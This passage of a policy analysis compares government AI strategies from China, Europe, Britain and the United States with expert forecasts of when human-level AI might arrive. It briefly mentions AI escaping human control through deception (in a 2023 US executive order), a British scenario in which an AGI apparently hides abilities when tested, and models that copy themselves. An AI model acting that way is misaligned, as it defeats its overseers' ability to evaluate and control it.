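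The fifth step, on duties and budgets, adds little. The capability to assess and control AI security, due by 2025, would be as useful for self-driving cars and facial recognition as for very advanced systems. The State Council listed four possible harms: changes to employment, effects on law and social theories, violations of privacy, and challenges in international relations. It asked for AI to remain "safe, reliable, and controllable" without saying what kind of system it meant.

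### The chance of HLMI before China's plan ended

The plan gives no date for general AI, so the 31-year gap between its 2030 end date and the expert forecast of 2061 reflects only how far ahead the State Council planned. The probability that experts gave to HLMI arriving within the plan period is more informative.

In the published ESPAI results, the experts gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025 and a 50% chance by 2061. If the probability rises in a straight line between those dates, it reaches about 16% by 2030, or roughly a one-in-six chance of HLMI arriving before the plan ended.

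Other ways of combining the same answers give lower figures:

| Method | Chance of HLMI by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Straight line between the published 10% and 50% years | 16% |
| Raw medians of respondents who named years | Just under 10% |
| Re-analysis by Zhang and colleagues | 7% |
| Raw medians of respondents who gave probabilities (straight line from 1% in 2026 to 10% in 2036) | 5% |

The results differ mainly because the two methods give different weight to the minority who expected HLMI soon. Grace and colleagues took the mean of everyone's probabilities, so a respondent who gave a 60% chance by 2030 counted for as much as twelve who gave 5%. Zhang and colleagues fitted a two-parameter curve to each person's answers and used the median of each parameter to build a group curve, which limits the influence of extreme answers. They cite evidence that this produces more accurate forecasts. The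 choice of method moves the 50% year only from 2061 to 2058, but it halves the chance by 2030.

The estimates thus range from about 5% to 16%. Planners have reason to prefer the lower figures as a single best estimate, but they might give the minority more weight when deciding whether to write a contingency plan, since the minority may know something the rest do not.

Chinese planners had a reason to assign a higher probability to HLMI by 2030, because respondents educated in China had a median forecast of 2044. If this group's 10% year was also 2025, which is probably too late given its much earlier median, a straight line between the two points gives about 21% by 2030. This estimate is weaker than the others because it relies on a subgroup and an assumed 10% year, but it suggests that the experts the State Council was most likely to consult saw HLMI before 2030 as a real possibility.

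HLMI by 2030 was unlikely at any of these probabilities, so the State Council could reasonably build its main plan around other outcomes. Its targets include no alternative in case HLMI did arrive by then, even though that would have undermined the plan's assumptions about jobs, industry and international competition all at once.

### European strategies and expert advisers

European plans covered shorter periods, in which forecasts gave HLMI a lower chance of arriving. Germany's 2018 strategy promised money up to 2025. The chance of HLMI by then was 10% in the ESPAI, or 2% in the later re-analysis. In March 2018, President Emmanuel Macron promised €1.5 billion for AI in France by 2022. With the forecast chance of HLMI so low in these periods, neither government needed a view about general AI to decide how to spend the money. In Britain, the House of Lords committee that reported on AI in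 April 2018 had invited evidence on how the technology would develop over the next 5, 10 and 20 years. The longest period ran to about 2037, by which time the chance of HLMI was 23% on the straight-line reading of the ESPAI.

Advisers were freer to discuss AGI, and mostly played it down. In January 2017, JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, completed a study of AI and AGI research for the Pentagon. They saw no sign in AGI research of the rapid progress that deep learning had brought to the rest of AI, and recommended that the Defense Department keep its AGI research modest. They were judging the state of the research, and their recommendation is compatible with many arrival dates for AGI.

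The European Commission's expert group on AI softened its text much as the European Parliament had. Its draft ethics guidelines of December 2018 listed AGI that improves itself without supervision among possible longer-term concerns. The group thought such systems belonged to the very distant future and admitted that its members could not agree on the passage. In the final guidelines of April 2019, it kept a short paragraph on hypothetical long-term concerns but moved AGI to a footnote, where it noted that many people considered such ideas unrealistic. Neither version gives a year for AGI. The group still advised keeping these concerns in view because there might be developments nobody could foresee, a reason to prepare that doesn't depend on a forecast.

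### The American plan reprints "decades away"

The clearest official statement of these years was carried over from 2016. In June 2019, the National Science and Technology Council updated its 2016 research plan. In the section on general-purpose AI, it wrote that there was no general consensus, but that "most AI researchers believe that general AI is still decades away".

The council carried this sentence over from its 2016 plan. In 2019 it added new material in shaded boxes and left the text below them unchanged, with a warning that some details might be out of date. The 2016 plan named no year but implied the same date as the White House report, 2036 at the earliest. Counted from 2019, the same words imply 2039. Reprinting a phrase like "decades away" makes the implied date later, in this case by three years, without anyone having to defend a new forecast.

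The new material gives no date for general-purpose AI. The council called it a "long-term goal", described recent progress as mostly confined to narrow, well-defined tasks, and asked for sustained funding of basic research. Its passage on general-purpose AI cited Stanford's long-running study of AI, an annual index of the field, a research roadmap and a Microsoft web page, but not the ESPAI, which was by then two years old. The council proposed no precautions, which is unsurprising because the update was designed to cover only research priorities and made no recommendations on governance.

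Officials asked for outside opinion before revising the plan and received nearly 50 responses. The AI society AAAI repeated its 2016 statement that most AI researchers were skeptical about superintelligent AI, in a letter included in *AI RFI Responses* (2018), published by NITRD, the federal program that coordinates computing research. The society's current and previous presidents, who developed the response with its government relations committee, blamed successes such as IBM's Watson and DeepMind's AlphaGo for a false impression that machines already had general intelligence. They said the difficulty of understanding intelligent behavior was "routinely underestimated".

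A poll of the AAAI's fellows supported the society's claim. Walsh describes the poll, in which the AI researcher Oren Etzioni asked when superintelligence would arrive. None of the fellows who responded chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. These answers are too coarse to give a median year, since "more than 25 years" covers both 2045 and 2400. They also concern machines well beyond human level, which ESPAI respondents doubted would quickly follow HLMI. Their median chance that machines would become vastly better than people at every profession was 10% within two years of HLMI and 50% within 30 years.

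Officials who asked only a few senior people about timing risked misjudging what the field believed. AI Impacts found that more than half of survey respondents thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist, although their forecasts varied enormously. A researcher could therefore have sincerely but mistakenly told an official that colleagues mostly agreed.

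### Where officials and researchers agreed

Officials and surveyed researchers agreed that general AI was more likely than not to be decades away. The surveys had moved toward the American position, which had not changed. The survey the White House cited in 2016 implied about a 41% chance of HLMI by 2036. The ESPAI's published figures implied about 22%, and the 2019 survey's about 12%, which is close to what an official might mean by "very unlikely".

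They also partly agreed on priorities. The ESPAI included an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell about why highly advanced AI might be dangerous. Of those who answered, 70% considered the problem at least moderately important, but 63% thought that working on it now was less valuable than working on other problems in the field. A government that acknowledges the subject but postpones it takes roughly the same position. However, 48% wanted society to give more priority to reducing the risks of AI, while 12% wanted less. The median respondent also gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of HLMI would be extremely bad (for example, human extinction). The European Parliament's deleted words about control and survival therefore described a danger that many researchers took seriously, even if they did not expect it soon.

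Researchers and officials differed in how they treated the early arrival of advanced AI. Researchers gave probabilities for it, some of them substantial, while officials wrote plans in which it did not happen.

The table compares the main documents with the forecasts closest in date. For China and Germany, the gap reflects only the year the plan ends, so the last column is the better guide. Ranges in that column come from different ways of aggregating the answers or, for the American plan, from the two possible starting years for "decades".

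| Document | Implied timeline | Median forecast | Gap in years | Chance of HLMI by the earliest date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Parliament, draft (May 2016) | Possible at any time up to about 2046 | 2040 (Müller and Bostrom) | Up to +6 | No earliest date |
| European Parliament, resolution (February 2017) | Open ("long-term") | 2040 (Müller and Bostrom) | None | No earliest date |
| China, development plan (July 2017) | After 2030 | 2061 (Grace and colleagues) | −31 | 5–16% |
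| Germany, AI strategy (2018) | After 2025 | 2061 (Grace and colleagues) | −36 | 2–10% |
| United States, research plan update (June 2019) | 2036 to 2039 at the earliest | 2060 (Zhang and colleagues) | −24 to −21 | 12–17% |

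## 2020–2022: forecasting platforms and compute models move earlier

Until 2019, officials who wanted an expert forecast of when advanced AI would arrive had little besides surveys of researchers, and the recent ones pointed to about 2060. Over the next three years, volunteers on a prediction website, a researcher with a model of computing costs and participants in a forecasting tournament produced their own dates. Many were earlier than 2060, and they differed from one another by decades.

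### Two questions on Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where anyone can predict events and gain or lose points for accuracy. For each question, it publishes a combined forecast that gives more weight to users who have been right before. *Through a Glass Darkly* (Alexander, 2023) describes its two most popular questions about general AI. Both ask when a single system will be able to explain its choices to judges and pass a Turing test, in which the judges try to tell a machine from a person. For the easier question, the system must also pass the SAT (an American college entrance exam), interpret ambiguous sentences and play video games. The harder one requires the system to build a Lego set, pass a programming interview and answer specialist questions from any field.

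Both milestones fall short of HLMI, though Metaculus users expected AI that beats people at everything to follow within one to five years. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice organization 80,000 Hours, finds the harder question both too strict and too lax. The question's robotics requirement could delay the date until well after AI can do most remote jobs. But the question doesn't test for long projects or original science, so a system could meet the criteria and still be unable to do those remote jobs.

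The median for the easier question started at 2055 and fell steeply after OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in mid-2020. According to a commenter in the 2022 forum thread *6 year decrease of Metaculus AGI prediction*, it reached a low of 2032 in August 2020 and had climbed back to 2047 by October 2021. The commenter guessed that it rose because users were disappointed not to have seen GPT-4.

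In April 2022, Google published a paper on PaLM, a language model much like GPT-3 but trained with far more computing power. The paper showed that extra computing power was still improving performance as earlier research had predicted. In May, DeepMind described Gato, a single network that could play Atari games, caption images and stack blocks with a robot arm. By October 31, the median for the easier question was 2028, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023). ChatGPT's release a month later barely changed the median.

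The harder question moved roughly in step with the easier one. *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), its Metaculus page, dates it to August 23, 2020. Sources disagree about its starting point. 80,000 Hours says the median was 50 years away as recently as 2020, while Alexander puts forecasts on the platform's AI questions in the late 2030s and early 2040s that year. The World Economic Forum's *Here's how experts see AI developing over the coming years* (2023) reports that Metaculus timelines shortened by about a decade in the spring of 2022. The harder question's median was 2040 at the end of October.

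An official who checked the easier question would have found a forecast of 2032 in August 2020, 2047 in October 2021 and 2028 in October 2022. The drop to 2028 followed published results, but the earlier 15-year rise had no obvious cause.

### The biological anchors model

In September 2020, Ajeya Cotra of the charitable foundation Open Philanthropy posted a draft report in which she tried to calculate, rather than intuit, when a developer could afford the computing needed to train "transformative AI". This means software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. AI could do that by complementing human workers, so the milestone is somewhat easier to reach than HLMI. The research group Epoch AI has explained the model step by step.

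Cotra first estimated how much computing, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP), the training would take with the methods of 2020. She treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computing had gone into "training" it. That question has no single answer, so she used six estimates, called biological anchors, and weighted them by plausibility.

| Anchor | Typical requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
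|---|---|---|
| One human brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-like network, short tasks (up to about 17 minutes) | 10³² | 15% |
| Network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-like network, medium tasks (17 minutes to 12 days) | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-like network, long tasks (12 days to 32 years) | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| All nervous systems since the first neurons evolved | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
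| More than any of these | Not estimated | 10% |

The task lengths measure how much experience a network needs before its trainers can tell whether a change has improved it. Cotra considered this the largest uncertainty in the model. For comparison, training GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP.

She then projected three trends. Better methods would halve the computing needed for a given result every two to three years. The price of computing would halve about every two and a half years, until it had fallen by a factor of a million. After 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy.

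The last step compared the computing power a developer could afford in each year with the weighted range of requirements. The share of that range a developer could afford was the probability of transformative AI by that year. This gave an 8% chance by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The probability passed 50% in 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

The anchors differ by a factor of ten trillion, but the dates they imply are much closer together. The three trends together increase the effective computing a developer can afford about tenfold every two and a half years, so a thousandfold error in the requirement moves the date by only about eight years. Errors in the trends matter more because they compound. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* notes that Cotra's median moved to 2090 under less favorable assumptions and to 2040 under more favorable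 ones.

Cotra's estimate of how fast methods would improve later proved the most wrong of her trends. She said she had spent the least time on it and had based it mainly on one paper about image recognition. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, compares her assumption of about 30% improvement a year with a later estimate of about 200%.

In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her median earlier, to 2040, and raised the chance by 2036 from 15% to 35%. She did so partly because she changed her definition. She had pictured a system that could do almost everything a remote worker does, but now thought automating most AI research would be enough, since faster research would soon produce the rest. She also found that she had underestimated by a factor of nearly ten how much computing a dollar bought in 2020, a difference of about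 two and a half years at the model's own rate. Deep learning had also kept improving with scale when it might have stalled, and scores on some benchmarks had risen faster than forecasters predicted.

Cotra also acknowledged social pressure. For two years people had constantly told her that her dates were too late and almost never that they were too early, although she thought most economists and machine-learning researchers would have said the opposite.

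### Researchers and superforecasters expect it later

Machine-learning researchers' forecasts had hardly changed since 2016. AI Impacts repeated its 2016 survey between June and August 2022, contacting about 4,271 authors from the same two conferences and receiving 738 responses (17%). The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports a 50% chance of HLMI within 36.6 years, by 2059. Grace and colleagues' paper on the 2023 survey gives 2060 for the 2022 survey, 13 years later than the 2047 found in 2023.

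The forecast date moved only two years between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, from 2061 to 2059. AI Impacts described the timeline as about eight years shorter because the wait had fallen from 45 years to 37, but six of those years had passed between the surveys. The researchers' views on safety changed more. In 2022, 69% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, compared with about half in 2016.

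The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which closed on October 31, 2022, included 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Only some of the experts specialized in AI. Participants debated in teams for four months and wrote out their reasons. On long-range questions, they were rewarded partly for predicting one another's answers.

One question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed by a given year. The median superforecaster gave this a 1% chance by 2030 and 20.5% by 2050. The experts as a whole gave 3% and 45.5%. Only five AI specialists answered, too few to represent their field, and they gave 9% by 2030.

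The other question was when a single system would pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to expose it, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in 100 hours of play or less. The superforecasters' median was 2060 and the experts' was 2046. The often-quoted 50% chance by 2060 refers to passing all these tests, not to AGI.

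The superforecasters seem to have thought AGI would be much harder to achieve than passing the bundle of tests. In a survey after the tournament, they gave a 13% chance that by 2070 there would be AI cheap and capable enough to substitute fully for human labor, or an equally profound transformation. That year is a decade after their median date for passing the tests. Their answers were not entirely consistent, since about 26% of them put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 50% or more, but about 38% agreed that it would arrive within the next 50 years.

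The next table compares the forecasts. Epoch AI compiled the figures in the first four rows and estimated some of them from fitted curves. The medians for the tournament's AGI question come from linear interpolation between the forecasts for 2050 and 2100.

| Forecast | Milestone | By 2030 | By 2050 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors (2020) | Transformative AI | 8% | 47% | 2052 |
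| Cotra's revision (2022) | Transformative AI, lower bar | 15% | 60% | 2040 |
| Metaculus, harder question (October 11, 2022) | Bundle of tests | 29% | 63% | 2039 |
| ESPAI (summer 2022) | HLMI | 12% | 40% | 2059 |
| Tournament experts (October 2022) | AGI, affirmed by Bostrom | 3% | 45.5% | About 2056 |
| Tournament superforecasters (October 2022) | AGI, affirmed by Bostrom | 1% | 20.5% | About 2077 |

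The medians span 38 years. The different milestones explain some of that gap, but probably not most of it. The tournament's tests were easier than Metaculus's harder question because they included only some of the same requirements, but the superforecasters' date was 20 years later. The superforecasters gave a 5% chance that anyone would pass the tests by 2035, while Metaculus forecasters gave the harder set a 29% chance by 2030.

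Forecasters with good records also disagreed. Samotsvety (2023), a team chosen for strong results on Metaculus and in forecasting contests, estimated a 31% chance that by 2030 a system could pass a demanding Turing test against a highly capable person with experts on call. The superforecasters also had excellent records, mostly on short-term geopolitical and economic questions.

### Three official documents from 2021

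The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up in 2018 as an independent adviser, published its *Final Report* in March 2021. Its chair was Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and its members included senior figures from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, so it had better access to the industry than most official bodies.

The commission wanted the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025, and asked Congress to double non-defense spending on AI research each year until it reached $32 billion in fiscal year 2026. It gave no year for AGI, but wrote that progress toward more general capabilities might come in leaps and bring new risks. It advised the government to monitor advances and invest in keeping systems aligned with human goals. The White House gave similar advice in 2016, but also said that general AI was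 decades away, which the commission did not. The implied timeline for AGI is after 2025, but this is a weak bound because 2025 was a deadline for adopting existing technology.

In April 2021, the European Commission proposed the AI Act, a law that would sort AI systems by the risk of their intended use. Providers of systems for recruitment, credit scoring or border control, for example, would have to meet strict requirements. The proposal had no category for general-purpose systems, which have no single intended use, although GPT-3 had been available for almost a year. The Commission could add high-risk uses later, but only within eight areas fixed in the text. It evidently expected to regulate many specialized products rather than one system that could perform all their functions.

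Member states' governments began to fill this gap in November 2021 by adding provisions on general-purpose systems. Their agreed position of December 2022 would have applied some of the high-risk requirements to those systems. These changes were a response to models already on sale, so they are weak evidence of when governments expected AGI.

A law has no end date, so its first full review is the best substitute for a plan period. The European Commission thought the rules could apply from late 2024 at the earliest, and the proposal called for an evaluation three years after that, around 2027.

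Britain's *National AI Strategy* of September 2021 was a ten-year plan ending in 2031. It was more direct about AGI than the other two documents. The government wrote that it took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning AGI whose goals conflict with human ones. The government also promised to assess long-term AI safety across departments and to work with defense officials and researchers on catastrophic risks.

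The wording still suggests that officials expected AGI after 2031 but did not rule out an earlier arrival. The government said that AI could cause many difficulties long before full AGI, and none of the plan's three assumptions concerned AGI. They were that countries would compete for people, data, computing and finance, that AI would become mainstream in much of the economy, and that regulation would have to keep pace. The phrase "long term" is weaker evidence of a late date than it looks, because the strategy's timetable used it for anything from 12 months onward.

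### One plan, two probabilities

For each document, the table gives two groups' October 2022 estimates of the chance of advanced AI within the plan period. Values for years between published figures are linear interpolations.

| Document | Period ends | Metaculus, harder question | Tournament superforecasters, AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| US commission, final report | 2025 | 10% | Below 1% |
| EU, draft AI Act | 2027 | 18% | Below 1% |
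| UK, National AI Strategy | 2031 | 31% | 2% |

The Metaculus forecast implied nearly a one-in-three chance that AGI would arrive during the British government's ten-year plan, which made one sentence of concern about AGI a weak response. The superforecasters gave lower odds, so by their estimate that sentence and a promise to study the subject were arguably ample. Both forecasts came more than a year after the strategy, but officials could have read the biological anchors model while drafting it. That model gave transformative AI a 10% chance by 2031.

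The gap in years depends just as much on which experts are used. The only official date found for this period is a recollection. In 2025, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said that when the EU negotiated its 2021–2027 budget, it had expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050. If approaching human reasoning roughly means AGI, that date is the same as Cotra's in 2020, 11 years later than the Metaculus median from October 2022, 9 years earlier than the machine-learning researchers' median, and about 27 years earlier than the superforecasters'.

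## 2023–2024: governments take up frontier AI after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Over the next two years, officials wrote far more about advanced AI than before, usually calling it "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable existing ones. Because this definition refers only to existing models, governments could impose duties on AI companies without deciding when AGI would arrive, and most did. A few official bodies discussed AGI directly, and one asked Congress to fund it, but none adopted a date for its arrival.

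### Expert forecasts move earlier

The third ESPAI ran from October 5 to 24, 2023, just before a burst of official activity. Grace and colleagues invited researchers who had published in six leading AI venues, instead of two, and offered each of them $50. They received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15% according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The published forecast for HLMI combines the answers of 1,714 respondents and gives a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. In the summer 2022 survey, those years were 2029 and 2060.

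The 50% year had moved by 13 years in about 14 months. ChatGPT and GPT-4 probably explain the change. The larger sample doesn't, because researchers from the four new venues gave almost the same date as those from the original two. Researchers moved their dates for 32 specific tasks by only one year on average, but they already expected most of those tasks within a decade, so those dates had less room to move.

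Question wording still affected forecasts more than a year of progress did. Respondents who named years put the 50% point 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away.

Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner. Grace and colleagues list the platform's 2023 median as 2039, but this figure probably predates ChatGPT, since the median for the harder question was already 2039 in October 2022. By January 2025, the median was 2031, with a 25% chance of general AI by 2027, according to 80,000 Hours.

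Company leaders gave the earliest dates. OpenAI wrote in July 2023 that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, could arrive within the decade. In an interview that October, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. A year later Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that "powerful AI" could come as early as 2026. 80,000 Hours puts the leaders' estimates in January 2025 at two to five years. It notes that they have a motive to exaggerate, but also that they see new systems first and had recently been more accurate than other groups.

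### The American research plan loses its date

In May 2023, the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* replaced a plan that had used the phrase "decades away" in both of its editions. The update's section on general-purpose AI omits that phrase and contains no other statement about timing. It describes foundation models, which developers train on large amounts of unlabeled data and adapt to many uses, as a step toward general-purpose AI. The council named GPT-4 among systems with skills that "might begin to resemble intelligence within certain domains". It called general-purpose AI a "vision" for researchers to work toward.

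The council may have dropped the old date because it lost confidence in it, but the omission could also be a result of editing. In 2023, unlike in 2019, it kept only the passages of the old text that it considered relevant. It judged the 2019 strategies broadly valid and had asked for public comments in February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT was released.

In 2016, the plan implied that AGI would arrive in 2036 at the earliest. The 2023 plan left the timeline open, but the council never proposed an earlier date. The 2023 plan's safety chapter lists an existential risk from AGI among the long-term dangers, but doesn't say how long "long-term" is.

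### Duties that depend on computing power

On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers of the most powerful models to report their training plans, security measures and safety tests to the government. The requirement covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition.

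The general threshold of 10²⁶ operations gives some idea of what officials expected. Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and that the computing used for leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, developers would reach the threshold, five times GPT-4's total, in about a year. It thus excluded the models already on the market but was likely to cover the next generation. In Cotra's biological anchors model, the smallest typical requirement for transformative AI was 10²⁸ operations, a hundred times the threshold. Officials evidently based the threshold on existing models rather than on an estimate of what AGI would need.

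The order listed three dangers: help with making biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, automated cyberattacks, and models that escape human control through deception. Companies had to begin reporting within 90 days, and most of the order's other deadlines fell within about a year. The order is good evidence that the White House thought dangerous capabilities might appear soon, but it never mentions AGI and so gives almost no evidence about it. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

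The European Union chose a lower threshold for training compute. Its AI Act, in force since August 1, 2024, includes rules for general-purpose models, which the 2021 proposal lacked. All providers of such models must document them. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the provider must also evaluate such a model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 already exceeded that threshold. One of the law's recitals mentions models that copy themselves or train other models, but legislators did not refer to AGI or any date for it.

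The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission must review the whole law by August 2029. Linear interpolation between the two years for which ESPAI published probabilities gives a 14% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by then. Metaculus's January 2025 figures give about 38% for its harder question. Legislators made the law easier to adjust than the proposal was by letting the Commission change the computing threshold without waiting for the review.

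On November 1, 2023, two days after Biden's order, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England. They saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier models and called it "especially urgent" to understand the risks, because AI was changing quickly and unpredictably and investment was accelerating. They agreed to meet again in 2024. The declaration gave no date for AGI, since it did not need one and so many governments would have found it hard to agree on one.

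Biden's National Security Memorandum on AI, of October 24, 2024, came closer to a forecast. According to the memorandum, nobody could predict technological change with certainty, but the causes of recent progress "show little sign of abating". It listed these as better algorithms, more efficient hardware, industry investment and larger datasets. AI might therefore continue to become more powerful and general, though the memorandum did not specify how far or by when. It gave the government's AI Safety Institute 180 days to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release, a step worth taking whatever the timeline for AGI.

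### A British paper lists the dates

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises British ministers, engaged more fully with the forecasts than any other official body in this period. It wrote *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* for the Bletchley summit and published it in October 2023, with a notice that the report did not state government policy. GO-Science consulted more than 50 experts, and the acknowledgments include Legg, his DeepMind colleague Demis Hassabis, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks.

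GO-Science defined AGI as human-level or higher performance across most cognitive tasks. It reported that surveys from 2011 to 2022 had put the year by which human-level AI was 50% likely between 2040 and 2068. Experts it spoke to gave dates for an initial AGI ranging from 2025 to 2070, while others did not consider it possible. Several people at the leading laboratories thought some form of AGI possible within five to ten years (2028 to 2033).

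The document's implied timeline is therefore anywhere from 2025 to never. That range accurately reflects the disagreement but doesn't help planners much, and GO-Science didn't say which dates it found more credible. It warned that people who predict AGI soon often have a commercial interest in it. It also called quantitative forecasting "a limited tool", because forecasts rest on assumptions, often draw on narrow expertise and leave out factors such as regulation and public acceptance. Unlike the first warning, this one applies equally to late dates.

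GO-Science then argued that AGI might not be a productive concept to focus on, because a model's risks depend on its capabilities and how people use it, not on how many tasks it can do as well as a person. A model that can help someone build a biological weapon is dangerous even if it is bad at most other tasks. This argument is more convincing than the White House's claim in 2016 that the right policies were almost the same whatever one believed about superintelligence. It shows that the AGI label is unimportant, but timing still matters, since GO-Science itself warned that precautions could fall behind if risky capabilities developed quickly or unexpectedly.

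### Five scenarios for 2030 and a 16% chance

The paper also sketched five futures for 2030, designed to let departments test their policies. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) describes them in full. GO-Science staff and outside experts picked five uncertain factors (capability, access, safety, use and global cooperation) and described two extreme outcomes for each. For capability, the lower extreme was gradual improvement under human oversight. The upper one was "initial AGI", a system that improves itself, sets its own goals and can act without human input, including in the physical world.

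GO-Science considered two outcomes for each of five factors, which gave 32 combinations. It eliminated the implausible ones, leaving 13, and experts voted to help choose a final five that were varied and interesting. In one of these, a large company launches a service near 2030 that it calls AGI, and the evidence seems to support the claim. The system can do almost any cognitive task without specific training, and evaluators suspect that it may hide some of its abilities when it detects a test. In another scenario, open-source developers combine several systems into highly capable autonomous agents. GO-Science gave both scenarios its top score for capability. At the low end, in "AI Disappoints", systems in 2030 still struggle with multi-step tasks.

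The 2023 ESPAI provides a probability to set beside these stories. On a straight line between the two published years, the chance of HLMI by 2030 is 10% + (3 × 2%) = 16%. The raw medians of the respondents who named years give almost the same result. Other forecasters disagreed widely:

| Forecast | Milestone | Chance by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters (October 2022) | AGI, affirmed by Bostrom | 1% |
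| ESPAI, respondents who named years (October 2023) | HLMI | 15% |
| ESPAI, published result (October 2023) | HLMI | 16% |
| Samotsvety (2023) | Demanding Turing test | 31% |
| Metaculus, harder question (January 2025) | Bundle of tests | 44% |

One of GO-Science's five scenarios has a system called AGI. That share, 20%, is close to 16% only by coincidence, because GO-Science chose the scenarios for variety and wrote that they were not predictions. If it had kept all 13, the share with AGI could have been quite different.

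The October paper includes the scale British intelligence analysts use to turn probabilities into words, which labels 10–20% "highly unlikely". The survey's 16% chance of HLMI by 2030 falls in that range, but GO-Science still wrote a scenario for something similar. In 2016, the White House had treated a similar judgment as a reason to leave general AI mostly out of current policy. The British definition of AGI is also easier to meet than that of HLMI, so respondents would presumably have given AGI by that definition more than a 16% chance.

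The scenarios had less influence on what GO-Science recommended. It listed reducing bias, spreading AI skills and strengthening international collaboration as "low regret" areas for policy, and these look worthwhile in all five futures. But choosing only policies that do well in every scenario excludes precautions that are useful only if AGI arrives, however likely AGI is. GO-Science also advised departments to test their plans against each scenario separately, which could reveal missing precautions.

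The full report is dated January 2024, but the government did not publish it until April 2025. GO-Science's later *AI Scenarios 2030* says the first set of scenarios had been widely used across government. Some departments may therefore have been planning with the detailed AGI scenario while outsiders had only the shorter version from October 2023.

### The House of Lords looks three years ahead

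The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI*, published in February 2024, considered only how language models would develop over the next three years, to about early 2027. The committee thought a catastrophe that killed thousands of people in Britain was unlikely in that time, though it could not rule one out.

The committee was more confident about existential risks. In a passage quoted in IBTimes UK's *House of Lords Report Urges UK Government to Reevaluate AI Safety Focus*, it said these were "almost certain" not to materialize within three years and "highly likely" not to within a decade. It wanted the government to keep watching for such risks but focus on AI's opportunities and on more limited, immediate harms.

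These are dates for a disaster, not for AGI, so they don't conflict with the ESPAI forecasts of a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and, by straight-line interpolation, 24% by 2034. As in 2016, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that HLMI's long-run effect would be extremely bad. Multiplying 24% by 5% gives about 1%, and some of that harm would come after 2034. This estimate is very rough, because the medians come from separate questions, but it suggests the committee's conclusion was reasonable given the survey's numbers.

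The committee's wording was less careful. On the intelligence analysts' scale, "highly likely" means 80–90%, which would leave a 10–20% chance of an existential disaster within ten years. The committee surely did not mean that, since such a risk would justify far more than monitoring. In a later debate, printed in Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*, one peer objected that the three-year assurance was little comfort to people who hoped to live longer than that. The assurance is also little help in deciding on precautions that take more than three years to prepare.

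### Three answers in Washington

In May 2024, a bipartisan group of four senators led by the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, published a roadmap for AI policy. They noted that there was great uncertainty about AGI and no agreed definition of it. They asked Senate committees to work with experts to define AGI, estimate how likely it was and how large the risks would be, and then design a policy based on the results. This suggests that the Senate had no timeline of its own, and the senators set no deadline for the estimate. They also endorsed the National Security Commission's target of $32 billion a year for non-defense AI research.

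The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to report on relations with China, went much further in November 2024. Its first recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, which it defined as AI that equals or exceeds people in all cognitive domains and surpasses "the sharpest human minds at every task". It asked for multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-center companies, and top defense priority for their supplies.

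The commission did not say when it expected AGI. The commissioners presumably thought AGI could be built within the life of a large government program, since the original Manhattan Project took about three years, from 1942 to the first atomic test in 1945, and there would be little point in racing toward something 40 years away. This inference from a comparison is too loose to yield a year. The commission's recommendation did not bind Congress, but it shows how far official advice had moved since January 2017, when the JASON scientists told the Pentagon to keep its AGI research modest.

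Four weeks later, the bipartisan House task force on AI published a report with 66 findings and 89 recommendations. It did not estimate when AGI would arrive either. The task force advised Congress to legislate incrementally because the technology was changing quickly. This approach assumes Congress will have time to pass the next law before AI changes too much, but the task force offered no forecast to support that assumption.

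### Present systems or an expected date

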